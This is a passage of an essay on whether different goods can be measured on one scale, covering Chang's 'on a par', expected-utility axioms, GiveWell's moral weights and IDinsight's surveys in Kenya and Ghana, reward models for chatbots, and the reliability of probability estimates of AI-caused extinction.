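Some philosophers reply that one career really is better, or that they are exactly equal, and the student just doesn't know which. Chang answers with the case of a woman who tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds neither tastier. A more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. She knows how the drinks taste to her. Careers are a harder case, because the student can't know how she will feel about the law in twenty years. Chang thinks people can still be confident in such cases, like a hiring committee that has read everything two candidates wrote and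 concludes that neither is more talented. This example is less convincing than the tea, since committees are sometimes confident and wrong.

Many philosophers conclude that the two careers are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable, but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par". She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and supposes that neither was more creative and that they weren't equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small change of this kind can't make two artists incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument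 is probably a version of the puzzle about heaps. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but someone who keeps reasoning this way will end up calling a single grain a heap.

Chang thinks a person can commit herself to one of two options that are on a par, and that her commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. If she is right, the student need not choose arbitrarily. But the student still can't give each career a score on a single scale, whether the two are on a par or incomparable.

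### The four axioms

Economists have a precise account of when one scale is possible. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences among gambles a person can represent with numbers. Demski lists their four conditions, or axioms, on the Alignment Forum, a rationalist site for AI research. In words, they are:

- Completeness. Given any two gambles, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
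- Transitivity. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with a 30% chance of A to the same gamble with a 30% chance of B instead, and likewise for any other chance.

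Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet all four conditions, we can give every outcome a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The theorem doesn't restrict what a person cares about. A woman who turns down a fortune to live near her mother can satisfy the axioms, and so can a miser. The numbers are derived from a person's preferences, so they can't be used to show whether those preferences ought to be different. Effective altruists would therefore be wrong to cite the theorem as proof that a person should maximise total welfare.

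The preferences of Chang's student violate completeness. She doesn't prefer either career, but she isn't indifferent, because then the pay rise would have decided her choice. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) showed that economists could build a similar theory without this condition. Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, since it misdescribes real people and is hard to accept even as an ideal.

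*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, shows that without completeness, a person may need several sets of numbers instead of one. Suppose philosophy scores 9 for interest and 3 for security, while law scores 4 and 8. If the student counts interest double, philosophy scores 21 and law 16. If she counts security double, law scores 20 and philosophy 15. She finds both ways of counting reasonable and prefers one career to another only when both ways agree, so here she has no preference. A pay rise that adds 1 to law's security brings its totals to 17 and 22. The better-paid law job now scores higher than the original one both ways, but still lower than philosophy when interest counts double, so she still has no preference between it and philosophy. She is using the numbers sensibly, but they don't give her a single ranking.

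Defenders of completeness reply that such gaps can cost her money. Suppose the student holds an offer of the better-paid legal job. She swaps it for a post in philosophy, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps that for the original, lower-paid legal job for the same reason. She has lost $1,000 and gained nothing. In a 2023 post called *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley answered that she can refuse any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. To follow this rule, she only has to remember her earlier choices.

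Many philosophers now think that rationality doesn't require completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Most decision theorists require only that a person be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself. The student could do this by deciding to count either interest or security double.

### What a budget reveals

People who use explicit weights have a more practical reply: nobody can avoid weighing goods against each other. IDinsight, a research organisation that works for governments and charities in Africa and Asia, makes this case in a report for GiveWell, *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. The report points out that every donor or policymaker with limited money trades some goods against others, and concludes that "they are already assigning values to these outcomes". A commenter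 in the LessWrong discussion *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* argued similarly that a real system facing a choice will do something, and that what it does implies preferences, however weird.

This reply infers too much from a choice. Suppose the minister can spend her last million on either a clinic that would save 10 lives or a court that would settle 500 cases, and she picks the clinic. At most, she has treated a life as worth no less than 50 cases. She might think a life is worth 5,000 cases, or she might have tossed a coin. If she had measured something, another minister with the same information should get roughly the same answer, but having to choose doesn't guarantee that.

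A better argument for stating the weights is that doing so can expose inconsistent trade-offs. Suppose the minister cuts a clinic in the north of the country that would have saved one life, so that a court can settle 5 more cases. In the south, she saves one life by closing a courtroom that would have settled 20 cases. If she reversed both decisions, the same number of people would live and the courts would settle 15 more cases. She lost those 15 cases because she weighed lives against court cases differently in each place, and she might never have noticed without writing the weights down.

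She could avoid the waste by counting a life as equal to 10 cases everywhere, or to 15, so the argument is no reason to choose one number over the other. An organisation that makes many decisions needs a consistent rate, but it can set one as a town sets a speed limit, without supposing that anyone discovered the rate.

### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell publishes its moral weights, which are numbers stating how much one outcome or being counts relative to another. Its unit is the value of doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. In its current weights, GiveWell (2025) counts preventing a newborn's death as 84 units, a five-year-old's as 134 and a forty-year-old's as 86. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts as 2.3. These weights help direct large sums of money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations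 for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and its partner Good Ventures were committing $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years.

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* describes three ways to spend $10,000. Very roughly, the money could double the consumption of 15 people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. GiveWell counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as one unit, so the first option is worth 15 units. Correcting one child's clubfoot counts as 30, so eight come to 240. Preventing the death of a child between one and four years old counts as 127, so the third option comes to 254 if both children are that age.

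Malaria prevention beats cash here on almost anyone's weights, since preventing a death only has to be worth more than seven and a half doublings of consumption. The ranking of malaria prevention and clubfoot treatment, however, depends on the exact weights. If a corrected clubfoot counted as 32 instead of 30, the order would reverse. GiveWell's full models include further benefits, so these totals are only an illustration. But a donor who can't say whether eight children walking normally matter more than two children living is in much the same position as Chang's student, and a difference of 14 units should not change her mind.

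GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and says these weights came from "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". In GiveWell's podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, chief executive Elie Hassenfeld says that these questions have no clear true answers and that he doesn't think GiveWell is especially well placed to answer them.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

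For several years GiveWell invited its staff to propose moral weights and used the median. In August 2019 those weights were 47 for the death of a child under five and 85 for anyone older. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help, so GiveWell paid IDinsight to survey people in similar circumstances. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that interviewers spoke to about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana between May and September 2019.

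They used two main methods to compare lives with money. In one, the interviewer described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and asked what the respondent would pay for a medicine that reduced this to 15. People offered about $204 on average for a child under five. Dividing that by the 5-in-1,000 reduction in risk gives about $41,000 for each life saved. The figure for older people was about $34,000.

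In the other method, respondents chose between two programmes for their community. For example, one programme saved six young children and gave $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. The interviewer then changed the number of families to see when respondents would switch programmes. Of the respondents, 54% switched at some point and 8% always chose the cash. The remaining 38% always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers.

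Alice Redfern, then a manager at IDinsight, explained in her talk *Moral weights in the developing world* why people refused to trade a life for cash. Some said that any child might grow up to help the whole community. Others thought that nobody could compare a life with money. One person in Migori County, Kenya, thought it better to spend all the money on one sick child than to give everyone cash.

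IDinsight based its estimate on each person's answers to three randomly chosen questions, which in effect capped how much a refusal could count. Redfern said her team needed the cap to get a workable number, and that counting the refusals in full would have made the result about 50 times as high. This method put the value of a young child's life at about $91,000. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* gives a central estimate of $65,906, the average of the two methods.

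So the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers treated people who rejected the question. Those people ranked a life above any amount of money, whereas Chang's student couldn't rank her two careers. Someone who ranks a life this way can satisfy completeness but violates continuity, because they won't accept any risk to the child, however small, in return for money. Few people live like that, since parents accept a tiny risk every time they put a child on a bus.

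The answers to the medicine questions have problems of their own. Only about 34% of respondents could correctly say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 is the larger risk. In an earlier pilot, making the imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. Similarly, the people who wanted to save birds from oil ponds hardly offered more for a hundred times as many birds. The answers also varied with the wording of the question, which makes them harder to trust as a measure. Redfern said that when interviewers asked directly whether to save a life or hand out cash, people tended to choose life and never switch, whereas an indirect question made them willing to trade.

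### How GiveWell used the answers

GiveWell raised its weights to 100 for a death at any age, which was closer to the respondents' valuations but still below all of them. In GiveWell's units, their answers to the medicine questions implied 143 for a young child and 118 for someone older, and their choices between programmes implied 318 and 167.

The following year GiveWell wanted separate weights for each age, and it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors. According to GiveWell (2020), their answers made up 60% of the new age weights, and one staff member's weights made up 10%. The other 30% came from the years of life people lose when they die, which GiveWell used partly as a stand-in for the IDinsight survey because that survey's figures were too uneven. It wrote of the IDinsight survey that "we don't really trust the results". The donors did not set the rate between lives and income,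 which stayed at about 100.

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that this approach might make GiveWell one of the world's most democratic private foundations. That may be true, since few foundations ask recipients anything of the kind. But 70 rich donors had more influence than 1,820 poor people on how much a child's life counts relative to an adult's. GiveWell also decided which answers were credible, and it had reasons to. One of IDinsight's methods implied that people over 40 had negative value to their communities, which hardly anyone believes. Redfern also pointed out that in such studies people with higher incomes put a higher price on life, so a funder who simply deferred to the results could end up saving the rich first.

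In January 2025 GiveWell paid for new pilot surveys in Kenya and India. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* gave a 15% chance that a full survey would change its ratio for young children, then 116 to 1, by more than half. IDinsight tried several ways of making people's answers more realistic, but none made them more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said no number of cash transfers would persuade them to let one more child die. When asked to weigh cash against a young woman's access to contraception, nearly everyone refused to trade.

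In September 2025, GiveWell (2025) announced that it would spend up to $10 million in a year on programmes that raise incomes, and would judge them as if saving a life were worth 50 doublings of consumption instead of the usual 100. It would keep the usual rate for its health grants. This decision fits the theory of incomplete preferences rather well. GiveWell wrote that its weights were "a necessary tool, not an absolute truth", and that some donors, staff and recipients valued income more highly.

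Using two rates creates some of the waste that the minister could have avoided. Someone who believed firmly in 100 to 1 would move the $10 million to health. But GiveWell finds both rates reasonable, and it was risking less than 3% of what it had directed in 2024. Its approach fits poorly with the criticism that effective altruists treat their scale as a fact.

### Yudkowsky on the complexity of value

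Rationalists have their own argument against reducing value to one simple quantity. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants its user's wishes by the most probable route. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the distance. If the user adds that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries. Yudkowsky argued that no short list of conditions would make the wish safe, because the user's concern for his mother draws on almost everything he values.

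In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky applied this idea to the whole future. He imagined a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom, and so might find the best experience and repeat it for ever. He had also written that he would refuse a pill that gave him the joy of scientific discovery without the discovery. People want friendship, novelty, truth and much else, and he thinks a powerful AI that pursued only some of these could produce a worthless world. This has long been one of his main reasons for fearing AI, so it is unfair to accuse rationalists in general of caring only about the quantity of pleasure.

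However, values can be complex without being incommensurable. A judge at a baking contest may consider flavour, texture, appearance and a dozen other qualities and still rank every cake, whereas Chang's student has trouble ranking only two careers. Yudkowsky thinks that a consistent person's preferences would fit a utility function with many terms, and he was willing to weigh torture against dust specks. He therefore agrees with many humanists that many different things matter to people, but he doesn't accept that these things can't be ranked on a single scale.

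By Yudkowsky's standard, GiveWell's scale is extremely simple, since it mainly covers income, death and ill health. GiveWell acknowledges that the scale may miss the autonomy a woman gains from contraception, or the relief from stigma after surgery for a childbirth injury. Leaving these out can lead GiveWell to fund the wrong programme, but it can't lead to the kind of disaster Yudkowsky describes, because a charity that hands out bednets has limited power and its staff can notice when something goes wrong.

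### Richer models of value for AI

AI developers face the problem of measuring different goods on one scale when they train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to build a reward model, which gives each reply a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

If a woman asks a chatbot whether she should give up her job to look after her father, one reply might stress what she owes him and another her own future. If raters split evenly between them, the reward model will give both about the same score, as it would if the raters had found them interchangeable. A slightly more graceful sentence could then give one reply the higher score, and the chatbot would learn to favour that advice for everyone who asked. Chang's student avoids the same mistake when she refuses to choose her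 career on the basis of $1,000.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values. They say that a list of preferences leaves out people's reasons, and that a utility function doesn't allow for the possibility that some values are incommensurable. They would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected negotiate. A good assistant or tutor, for example, has duties that differ from giving each user whatever he would rank highest.

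In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested a way of collecting such values. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in that situation and why, and turned the answers into short descriptions of values. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. That is encouraging, though people can be content with a process that gives bad advice. In 2025, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Lowe, Klingefjord and others proposed "thick models of value", which would distinguish a person's lasting values from her passing wants and take account of the norms she shares with others.

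These proposals keep information that a single score loses, but they are harder to train and test. A developer can check whether a score has gone up, but people may disagree about whether a reply is what a good assistant would say. The chatbot still has to send one reply, just as the minister has to pass one budget. Chang has suggested that designers build AI systems to recognise hard choices and leave them to people. The chatbot could then explain what is at stake for the woman and her father, and let her decide. This would be harder for a system that assigns hospital beds at night, when the patients are asleep and the only doctor on duty is in surgery.

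## What does a probability mean when there is no data behind it?

A probability can describe how often something happens or how confident a person is. A doctor who tells a woman with a positive test that she has a 9% chance of cancer is relying on a count of earlier patients. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had no such count when he said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed AI causing an extinction and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. He worried that most people would hear "10%" from a scientist and assume it was an expert estimate.

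Hubinger's figure is a credence, or degree of belief, and people often have credences about single events. A juror may be 95% sure that a certain man set a certain fire, though nobody can rerun that night. But she can draw on what she knows about other fires and other witnesses, whereas nobody knows of another species that built a superhuman machine. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's figure, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of rain. People can check a rain forecaster by comparing hundreds of her forecasts with the weather, but they can't check forecasts of human extinction this way.

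Some people who give such figures admit the difficulty. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, called an estimate of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

### The betting argument

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed an argument that people should have credences even about single events, and that these should obey the rules of probability. If a ticket pays $1 when some event happens, and a woman would be equally willing to buy or sell it at 30 cents, her credence in the event is 0.3.

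Now suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that a party will win an election and also 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each, or $1.20 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay out $1, so she loses 20 cents whoever wins. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. To avoid it, her two credences must add up to 1, and similar examples support the other rules of probability.

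This shows that a person's credences should be consistent with each other, but not that they should be accurate. Someone who is 1% sure that AI will kill everyone and 99% sure that it won't is safe from a Dutch book, and so is someone with the opposite figures. The physicist David Wallace makes a similar point about decision theory. He describes a man who would rather jump into an alligator pit than lie on the beach, and would rather lie on the beach than jump into a snake pit. Decision theory requires this man to prefer the alligator pit to the snake pit, but it doesn't rule out his preferring the alligator pit to the beach.

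Extinction is also hard to bet on, because nobody would be left to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by having the doubter pay first. Caplan, who doubted that AI would end the world by 2030, gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people were still around then. But the terms of such a bet depend partly on how much each person wants money now, and the outcome can be confirmed only if the doubter is right.

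The argument also assumes that a person has one price at which she is willing either to buy or to sell a ticket. Many people would buy a ticket on extinction only below 2 cents and sell one only above 20 cents. They are also safe from a Dutch book, as long as they refuse to trade at prices in between.

### Masrani's objection

Vaden Masrani, a critic of Bayesian reasoning in effective altruism, argues that probability is powerful because it summarises measurements of the world. He doesn't object to counting when there is data, but he says Bayesians are tempted to replace the dataset with their beliefs and carry on calculating, and so claim knowledge they don't have. He made this argument in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, one of a series of exchanges with an effective altruist called Mauricio.

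Masrani also argues that nobody can predict humanity's future. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that we can't predict what we will discover, because if we could, we would know it already. Masrani accepts conditional predictions that one event would follow if another happened first. But he thinks Popper's argument rules out unconditional predictions, even those stated as probabilities, like Toby Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

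Popper's argument doesn't go that far. A physicist in 1935 didn't know how to build an atomic bomb, but he could reasonably have thought that someone was more likely to build one than a time machine. He could rank the two without knowing what anyone would discover. But a ranking is much less precise than a figure of 10%, and Masrani is right that the physicist knew nothing that would have let him choose between 10% and 3%.

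Mauricio replied that people can't avoid acting on credences. How sure he is that it will rain affects whether he packs an umbrella, so he may as well make his credences as accurate as he can, using data where they exist. Masrani answered by trying to choose his breakfast drink by expected value. He would need to list the possible results of drinking coffee or tea, such as burning his mouth, give each a probability, and decide how much each matters. Those are decisions too, and making them by expected value would require further decisions, and so on forever.

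This shows that judgement has to come before calculation, much as Joseph Weizenbaum thought, but it doesn't make the calculation useless. An accountant also has to judge which costs to include before adding them up.

Mauricio's better argument is that if the second-best explanation of where AI is heading implies serious danger, it would be reckless to ignore it, even though it is probably wrong. Masrani replied that people don't improve an explanation by averaging it with its rivals, or physicists would average quantum mechanics and general relativity. But Mauricio was trying to decide which dangers to take seriously, not to produce a new theory. A doctor who thinks a man's chest pain is probably a strained muscle, but might be a heart attack, orders a heart test without diagnosing something halfway between the two.

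Masrani also asks which experts we should listen to, since theologians who study the end of the world issue warnings too. One answer is to listen to people whose earlier forecasts came true, which researchers have since tried to do.

### Rough numbers and ranges

Defenders of credences say that even a rough number rules out some possibilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that experts often make forecasts too vague to be wrong. Harford's invented example is a forecast that the economy of Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which doesn't specify what counts as a crisis or how soon it might come. Similarly, an adviser who tells a minister that AI "could" kill everyone might mean a chance of one in a million or one in three. If he says 5%, and certainly no more than 20%, the minister knows that he rejects both, but not whether he is right.

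Scott Alexander defended invented figures in his 2013 essay "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics". He imagined a doctor who can't remember how common breast cancer is. In the earlier example, 1 woman in 100 had it, and a positive test meant a 9% chance of cancer. A doctor who wrongly guesses 3 in 100 and applies Bayes' rule to the same test will get about 24%. That is too high, but much closer to 9% than the 90% many people would guess.

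The doctor's guess works so well because she had to invent only one number, while researchers had measured the test's accuracy. Someone estimating the chance of extinction has to invent every number, but writing them down can still show that they are inconsistent. Suppose a man feels there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050. He also believes there is a 50% chance that anyone will build superhuman AI by then, a 20% chance that people would lose control of it, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. Those three figures multiply to 1%, so he has to change at least one of his four figures, though the arithmetic doesn't show which.

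A forecaster with no data might do better to give a range than a single number. A researcher might be unable to choose between three models of how AI will develop, which put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If she trusts them equally, her average is 3.7%. But two of the three models put the risk far below that, and a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know it. Bates makes this argument in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, well below the contest's range of 7% to 35%, but he would rather show readers the whole spread. By his figures, the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

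Someone who maximises expected value will still act on the average. The spread is more useful for deciding what to investigate, because a researcher who found out which model was right could revise their estimate from 3.7% to 10% or to almost zero. Reporting the spread is also more honest, although a spread calculated from guesses is no more reliable than those guesses.

Ranges often leave a decision open. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 5%, a minister whose range runs from 1% to 20% doesn't know whether to take it. Like the student who couldn't rank law and philosophy, she will need some other reason for her choice.

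People can also take a danger seriously without settling on a probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He had avoided the subject for fear of what he might conclude. He wondered how he could look his baby grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it.

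### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to improve on such guesses was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, recruited 169 people for it. About half were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions that resolved within two years. The others were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

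Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, initially with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts and later in teams that mixed the two. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so they paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, and treats the results as the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe.

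Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Few people changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active, and even though they could earn money by persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came, and another wished for live calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But people who gave AI a high chance of causing extinction also tended to give high chances to nuclear war and disease,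 which suggests that temperament, or a general view of how fragile the world is, influenced their answers.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes its attempt to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Someone who asked only one group would have got a figure that the other considered wrong by a factor of about 170.

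About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a neutral sample of their fields. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen, while Ord had considered engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Careful people therefore disagreed even about which danger was larger, although Ord's figures cover slightly different dates and outcomes.

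The most awkward finding came from a separate survey of the public, in which people put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. Someone who thinks extinction is "extremely unlikely" may write 1% on a form that asks for percentages and 1 in 10 million on one that asks for odds. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among participants who already had views on the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the organisers hadn't tested it.

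### How accurate were they?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than the typical participant's, though there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

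Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. The institute looked at four tests of AI ability, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across the four tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

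These results partly support both Masrani and his opponents. Whether a machine would win a gold medal depended on discoveries nobody had yet made, but people could still give it a probability that others could later score. Those forecasts scored badly, as Masrani might have expected.

Superforecasters were wrong about AI progress, but that doesn't show they were wrong about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought any of the long-term disasters were. So the best short-term forecasters didn't share a view about extinction that others could adopt. The four AI tests are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, since a single surprise, that AI improved quickly, explains all of them.

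Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress, though. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected too little. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

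### Newer panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's current three-year panel, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The institute had to revise its first report after readers found a mistake in how it had presented a question about other people's forecasts. This kind of mistake is easy to make when a survey asks people to predict what others will forecast.

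In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves. Experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. These conditional forecasts are more useful than a single figure because readers can watch how fast AI improves and see which forecast applies. Masrani, who accepts conditional predictions in principle, would still want to know what measurements the 10% came from.

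The panel also asked about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters can learn from events of this size, as Harford points out, and may learn something about larger ones too.

Other surveys show how much the answers depend on who is asked and what they are asked. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That outcome is broader in one way than the panel's, since people could lose control of their future without dying. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety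 were also the least worried. They might worry more if they read the arguments, but people may also read the arguments because they are already worried.

AI systems also make these forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026, the median chance of an AI catastrophe on the same scale was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with the experts' 2% for 2050. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5%, for Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

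AI forecasting systems predict ordinary events very well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. But these systems earned their reputation on questions whose answers can be checked. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. A model's estimate of the probability of extinction may also depend heavily on what people have already written about extinction, in which case it would restate their guesses.

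### Should governments use these figures?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) considers three ways of supporting a probability. Insurers can use records of past car crashes. Astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, even if none like it ever has. For extinction by AI there are no past cases and no such laws, so only personal judgement is left. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting this judgement into figures makes speculation look like evidence, or in their words launders it through "pseudo-quantification".

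They also argue that a government in a liberal democracy owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, and that a number other reasonable people reject doesn't meet this obligation. This political argument is the most persuasive part of the essay. A company that has to stop a project because astronomers foresee an impact can check the orbit, but it has no way to check the median expert's estimate of 3%.

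Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to the risk with policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. They oppose drastic restrictions on AI development, which they think could make matters worse. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where the essay appeared, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

The reader is right, but many decisions don't require the figure. Requiring companies to report serious accidents places little burden on them and would be sensible whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be an enormous sacrifice, so its supporters have to believe that the danger is large. They can argue for this by describing how AI systems behave and what could go wrong, which others can then dispute. They would still be judging how likely the danger is, whether or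 not they put a number on it.

Narayanan also co-wrote the paper on the expert panel, along with many others. This is consistent with his position, since the panel is meant to collect precise forecasts that events can prove wrong.

A forecast can also be accurate but address the wrong question. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures might have been perfect, but they needed to ask whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a minister who knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe would still need to know what kind of catastrophe to prevent.

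### Pinker and Alexander

During a quarrel with Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander challenged him on 20 September 2026 to a debate with money at stake. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He admired Alexander and shared his enthusiasm for bets, but thought people should bet on predictions they can verify rather than on which speaker an audience will prefer. He stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous". Alexander answered in October, and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

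Pinker and Alexander disagree partly about probability. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three, higher than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Traders who misjudge Rubio's chances will lose money in 2028, and their prices change whenever he does well or badly, but no comparable event will correct Alexander's estimate.

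The tournament supports Pinker here. If asking for odds instead of percentages can lower people's answers by a factor of a million, and months of discussion can't bring informed people closer to agreement, then Alexander's one in five mostly reflects his own outlook. But Pinker is also expressing an outlook when he calls a scenario preposterous. He means that it is very unlikely, but he hasn't said whether that is one in a hundred or one in a billion. He avoids false precision, but his claim is even harder to test than Alexander's.

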